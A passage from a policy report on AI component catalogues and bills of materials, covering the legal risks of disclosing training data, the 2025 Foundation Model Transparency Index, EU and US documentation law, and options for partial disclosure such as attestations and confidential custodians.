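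The legal risk can easily exceed the cost of the paperwork. Naming a dataset of copied books in the record might raise the chance of a $10 million copyright claim by one percentage point, which adds $100,000 to the expected cost. Real claims can be much larger. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion.

This cost differs from the cost of the paperwork because the copyright owners may be entitled to the money. A supplier may withhold a fact for the same reason that someone else needs it.

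### What a complete record can expose

Developers often treat their training data as a trade secret. It can take years to work out which data to use and how to filter it, and publishing those choices would save competitors much of that work. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies are secretive about computing power for a similar reason. They also suggest that publishing the results of risk tests could help people who later sue over harm.

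Even a dataset's hash can be incriminating, because anyone with a copy of the same dataset can compute its hash and see that it matches the record. The same entry that lets a researcher trace poisoned data lets a publisher's lawyer show which books the developer listed as training material.

Protecting personal data is a weaker reason for secrecy, because it seldom justifies hiding that a dataset exists. Ngo gives patient records and customer behaviour as examples of data that organisations may withhold, and organisations clearly shouldn't publish such data. But Quillby can state that it trained its model on 12,000 customer conversations without revealing any of them.

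Suppliers that disclose flaws can look worse than those that withhold them. If one supplier lists six known flaws and a rival lists none, a hurried buyer may choose the rival. Buyers could correct for this by treating a lack of listed flaws as a bad sign, but only if they know what a complete record should contain.

### What leading developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much information companies publish about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other products on. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use.

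Seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models. The researchers compiled reports for the other six companies from public documents, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46 (the paper also gives 43, but 46 is consistent with its averages), Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

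The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators and made some others stricter, so the harder test probably explains part of the fall. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent.

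Some of the indicators are directly relevant to a component catalogue:

| Information | Companies that disclose it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Which models it derives from | 7 |
| How the company numbers and retires versions | At most 7 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Sources of licensed training data | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

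Companies scored lowest on training data. On average, they earned 15 percent of the points for describing its properties, such as size and languages, compared with 25 percent for data on how people use their models and 26 percent for computing power.

Even these figures somewhat overstate how much information is public. A company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming whoever has it, and it can generally also earn one if a contract forbids disclosure. This scoring is reasonable for an index of companies' behaviour.

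The total score also doesn't measure traceability well, because it gives an organisation chart as much weight as a model's lineage. Anthropic's score of 46 includes at most three of the 34 points for the resources used to build its model. Publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about data either. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba released the weights of their flagship models, and their scores averaged about 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

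IBM earned all 34 points for resources, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that individual companies' choices matter a great deal. That seems right, but IBM may also have less to protect. It put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at about $10 million, which is small by the standards of the largest developers.

Customers also seem to influence disclosure. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored 68 on average, compared with about 30 for the seven that also serve consumers. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask questions. Four companies are a small sample, and Amazon scored well below the other three. Still, the result undermines one company's excuse that it didn't take part because this kind of transparency didn't suit companies selling to businesses.

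### Supply first or demand first

In their memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson discuss two ways to get suppliers to produce AIBOMs. The first starts with supply: developers, buyers, governments and researchers agree on a minimum list of fields, and toolmakers then build software that fills them in cheaply. But nobody has to take part or finish. Companies might dismiss the work as an academic exercise, and talks without a deadline could go on for years while AI changes.

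A law or contract can create demand for information about components by requiring suppliers to know what is in their products, answer questions about risks and record what they don't know. Suppliers don't have to follow a set format or hand over a list of components. The payment card industry already has a rule of this kind, which requires an inventory of custom software and its third-party components. Governments could introduce a similar rule for AI now, without waiting for a standard.

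But customers would have to trust that the inventory existed and was adequate, and they would have to ask each supplier separately whenever a new threat appeared. Laws against false claims could deter lying only if the requirement was clear enough for a court to tell when someone had broken it.

If a government demanded a full AIBOM by a fixed date before people agreed on the contents, different buyers would ask for different things. Suppliers would have to present the same facts in several forms, and Friedman and Leiserson expect that many would fight the requirement instead of helping to improve it.

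The memo proposes that one working group write the specification while another works on contract language, uses for the data and a timetable. In the meantime, contractors would keep internal inventories, and the difficulties they encounter would inform the standard. The memo's sample legislation allows 540 days to settle the minimum elements and another 180 to add them to purchasing rules, about two years in total.

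Friedman and Leiserson recommend that a neutral non-profit bring the parties together. The Institute for Security and Technology is a non-profit that does this sort of work, so it could benefit from its own advice. The advice could still be right, and a government agency or trade association would also have its own interests.

### How well the history of SBOMs supports them

The US government started work on a common approach to SBOMs in 2018 but published the minimum elements only in July 2021. An executive order had directed it to do so two months earlier, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). This fits the combined approach well, because officials could draw on the earlier discussions to meet the order's deadline.

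More than 24 software bill of materials (SBOM) tools were signed up for a CISA showcase in 2024, and a commercial tracker listed 88 SBOM-related standards and regulations by June 2026. These numbers don't show whether anyone uses SBOMs to find vulnerable software. The organisations interviewed after Log4j had not used them for this, although the minimum elements for an SBOM were still new then.

Demand from the US government also weakened. The White House budget office had told agencies to collect security attestations from software suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs, but it withdrew those instructions in January 2026. A company that had invested in SBOMs only because of the instructions would then have had less reason to continue.

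The EU's experience supports the warning about demanding documents before a standard exists. The EU passed requirements for high-risk AI systems into law and asked standards bodies to write the technical details. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The EU then postponed the requirements, partly because of these delays. Only one of the standards had been published by October 2026. The AI Act covers much more than component lists, so a narrower rule might have worked better.

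Suppliers have more reason to withhold information about AI than about ordinary software because disclosing some AI components can expose them to legal risk. A company that lists a collection of pirated books as training data may be giving evidence against itself, while listing Log4j shows only that it uses a free library. A standard format won't remove that risk, so the combined approach will probably work better for software and model names than for training data.

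### What the law requires now

EU and US law already require some documentation, but very little of it has to be public.

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers that offer them in the EU | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Authorities and certification bodies; customers get some |
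| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers that offer them in the EU | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Authorities and companies that build on the model; **a training-data summary is public** |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: exploited vulnerabilities | Manufacturers of software and connected products sold in the EU | 11 September 2026 | Authorities and affected users |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: component lists | The same manufacturers | 11 December 2027 | Authorities, on request |
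| US federal purchasing | Suppliers, if an agency asks | No general attestation requirement since January 2026 | The agency |
| US medical-device law | Companies seeking clearance for "cyber devices" | March 2023 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Importers and manufacturers that file declarations | 17 March 2025 | The Commerce Department, on request |

The amended AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, 2026). Providers of high-risk systems must produce technical documentation describing each system's software components, training data, data provenance and testing. Authorities and certification bodies use this documentation to assess compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on what information they will share.

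The later dates come from an amendment of 8 July 2026, which took effect on 27 July. A shop assistant like Quillby's probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so these rules wouldn't require Quillby to document it.

The amendment didn't delay the rules for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. If the summaries name large public datasets, a researcher could use them to find developers who might have used poisoned data. However, the summaries may not identify the exact version of a dataset.

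The EU's voluntary Code of Practice offers developers one way to comply. It encourages signatories to consider publishing more of their documentation. Seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed in full by late 2025, and xAI had signed in part. These eight scored about 11 points higher on average than the others, but the code came out too late to explain the difference.

The 2024 Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's closest equivalent to an SBOM mandate. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to keep a machine-readable SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies, which is much less than CISA's 2026 elements cover. Manufacturers don't have to publish the SBOM, and it wouldn't normally include training data. A model available only as an online service may fall outside the law.

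The law's reporting rules are stricter. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more details within 72 hours. From December 2027, it must also publish information about the vulnerability once it has issued a fix. For ordinary code in AI products, these notices could be a useful source for a public catalogue.

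The 2021 US executive order on cybersecurity remains in force, but according to Morgan Lewis, the budget office's January 2026 memo replaced mandatory self-attestation with risk-based decisions by each agency. Ngo says the memo requires organisations to track components with SBOMs, but Morgan Lewis's account is more specific and better fits the memo's title, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. A June 2026 executive order on advanced AI called for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to leading models.

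The strictest US requirement is for medical devices. Manufacturers must give the FDA a software bill of materials (SBOM) that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, and the agency may refuse an application if the SBOM is inadequate. The Commerce Department first proposed an almost equally strict rule for connected vehicles, which would have made companies submit a software or hardware bill of materials every year. After commenters objected that the information was sensitive, it instead required companies to certify that they had checked their supply chains and to provide supporting documents on request.

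### Ways to disclose part of the record

A supplier that refuses to publish a full record may still agree to release part of it. Ngo suggests redacting private components and using encryption and signed attestations. In an attestation, the supplier vouches for a specific fact without showing the underlying record. For example, a European customer might want assurance that a model's developer collected all its training data under a data protection law. Similarly, a US law will require government contractors to certify that they don't use chips from three named Chinese companies, but its ban doesn't take effect until December 2027.

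Attestations suit questions that buyers can think of in advance. They do almost nothing to help the public trace a flaw discovered later, because nobody knew to ask about the component. They can also be false, like any signed record.

Answers to specific questions are more useful after a flaw is discovered. When the backdoor in Linnet 8B becomes public, a hospital could ask Corvane whether "corvane-large" derives from it. If all 500 customers ask privately, Corvane must answer 500 times and outsiders learn nothing. A catalogue could instead post the question once and publish every supplier's signed answer, including "unknown" and "declined to answer". If 60 out of 100 suppliers gave a clear yes or no, the public could see which of those 60 reported using Linnet 8B and which 40 had not given a clear answer.

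Competitors could abuse this system by asking about one dataset after another until they had reconstructed Corvane's recipe. The catalogue could prevent most of this by accepting questions only about components with a confirmed flaw. Suppliers worried about copyright claims might still refuse to answer questions about datasets, but they should find questions about software and parent models easier to answer.

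An independent auditor could inspect the full record, compare it with the supplier's files and publish an opinion. This would make the record more trustworthy, but a researcher who reads that a model passed its audit in March still wouldn't know whether it was trained on the poisoned Finch dataset. Audits provide little public traceability unless the auditor can also search the records when someone reports a flaw. Suppliers usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Outsiders may not know who did the checking. Wan and colleagues found that only five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

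The most promising compromise is for a custodian to hold confidential records from many suppliers. When someone reports that Finch is poisoned, the custodian searches every record, warns the affected suppliers and publishes a summary. If 14 of 100 suppliers had used Finch, the custodian could warn all 14 that day. The public would learn the number at once and perhaps the names later, which is much more than it would learn from an audit certificate. But outsiders couldn't check the search, and one break-in could expose every supplier's secrets.

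Storing ordinary hashes of dataset names or files wouldn't prevent this, because a thief could hash every well-known public dataset and look for matches. The custodian could instead use a keyed hash, which mixes in a secret number, and store that key separately. A thief without the key couldn't test guesses, but the custodian could still search for exact matches. Like any search by hash, this would miss altered copies.

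EU authorities could in principle run such searches on the documentation they receive under the AI Act. But that documentation is meant to show whether a particular system complies, so searching across suppliers would probably require new rules and a common format.

### The burden on small and open-source developers

Mandatory lists would cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. If record-keeping costs €10,000 a year, that is 0.001 percent of revenue for a company that earns €1 billion and 5 percent for one that earns €200,000. A volunteer who earns nothing from a model might stop sharing it. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment mostly provided more time.

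EU lawmakers accept part of this criticism. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that delays in preparing standards and national arrangements made the compliance burden heavier than expected, and that most EU companies are small or medium-sized.

Publishing training data can also put a developer at a disadvantage, because it gives copyright owners the kind of evidence that secretive competitors keep to themselves. A disclosure rule that applied to everyone would reduce this disadvantage, which is one of the better arguments for making disclosure mandatory.

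One reply to the objection is that the law can require less of small developers. The amended AI Act lets small and mid-sized companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation. It also exempts people who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence from the written agreements that other suppliers must make, but this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

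A basic record can take very little work to produce. The hobbyist who compressed Linnet 8B knows which model they started from, and a hosting site could fill in its package URL and commit automatically. Names, hashes and parent models can all be recorded with this little effort. The history of a dataset probably takes more work, since Ngo considers the tools for collecting such information underdeveloped and expects people to fill some gaps by hand.

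Governments could also put the obligation on whoever sells the finished product. If a hospital supplier uses a volunteer's model, the supplier would document it and bear the cost. This is fairer, since the supplier earns the money, but 50 companies might then send the volunteer the same questionnaire. The volunteer could avoid answering each one by putting the answers in a public record.

Exempting small developers entirely would make models much harder to trace. Suppose a chain has three lineage links, two made by companies that document 97 percent of their links and one by an exempt hobbyist. If hobbyists document 26 percent of theirs, roughly the current rate on Hugging Face, an investigator could follow the whole chain only about 24 percent of the time. It would make more sense to require everyone who publishes a derived model to give the parent model's identifier, and to require the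 longer list only from larger companies.
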